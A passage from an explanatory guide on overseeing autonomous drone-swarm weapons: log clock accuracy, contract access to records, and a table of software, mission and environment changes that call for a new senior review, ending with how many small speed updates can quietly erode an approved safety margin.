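The software made the swap, but people drew the map and removed the notice. Investigators with only drone 5's log would have stopped at the first step and found that the drone was working correctly.

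The clocks have to agree for this to work. If the operator's cancellation is recorded at 10:04:01 and the drone's entry into the village at 10:04:02, but each clock could be two seconds off, the records can't show which happened first. The vendor should state the largest clock error and show how the drones correct it when they lose their satellite signal.

The buyer should put access to these records in the contract, because it has more influence over the vendor before signing than after an accident, and the September text may not help. Türkiye said nobody should interpret that text as requiring states to share source code or training data. UNODA's summary of a report by SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, describes procurement as the stage when states specify how people and machines will interact. Investigators should also get their own copies of the logs, the mission file and the exact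 software version, so that the vendor can't alter them afterwards.

### Changes that need a new review

An approval covers a particular weapon in a particular use. Under Directive 3000.09, substantial changes to the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures can require a new senior review.

| Change | What to review again |
|---|---|
| New coordination software | How the group divides work, and what happens when messages go missing or drones drop out |
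| Retrained recognition software | Error rates on local vehicles, and whether all the drones make the same mistakes |
| More drones, or fewer operators | Time to agree, radio traffic and the operator's workload |
| A new area or season | Traffic, terrain, weather and the size of the box |
| A new target type or payload | The legal review and every limit that depended on the old one |
| Another group nearby | Identification, and how each system reacts to the other |
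| An enemy who has found a weakness | Tests by a team that tries to exploit it |

A spelling correction on the operator's screen doesn't need any of this, but somebody other than the vendor should decide which changes are minor. The programmer who removed the notice of the swap may well have thought they were only tidying the screen.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose ten updates each raise the drones' top speed by 5%, and the vendor classes every one as minor. The speed rises from 20 to almost 33 metres a second. With the same brakes and a one-second delay, the distance needed to stop grows from 60 to about 139 metres, so the approved 100-metre margin is no longer enough. Comparing each update with the previous version would never reveal the problem, so the reviewer should compare it with the last version that went through a full review.
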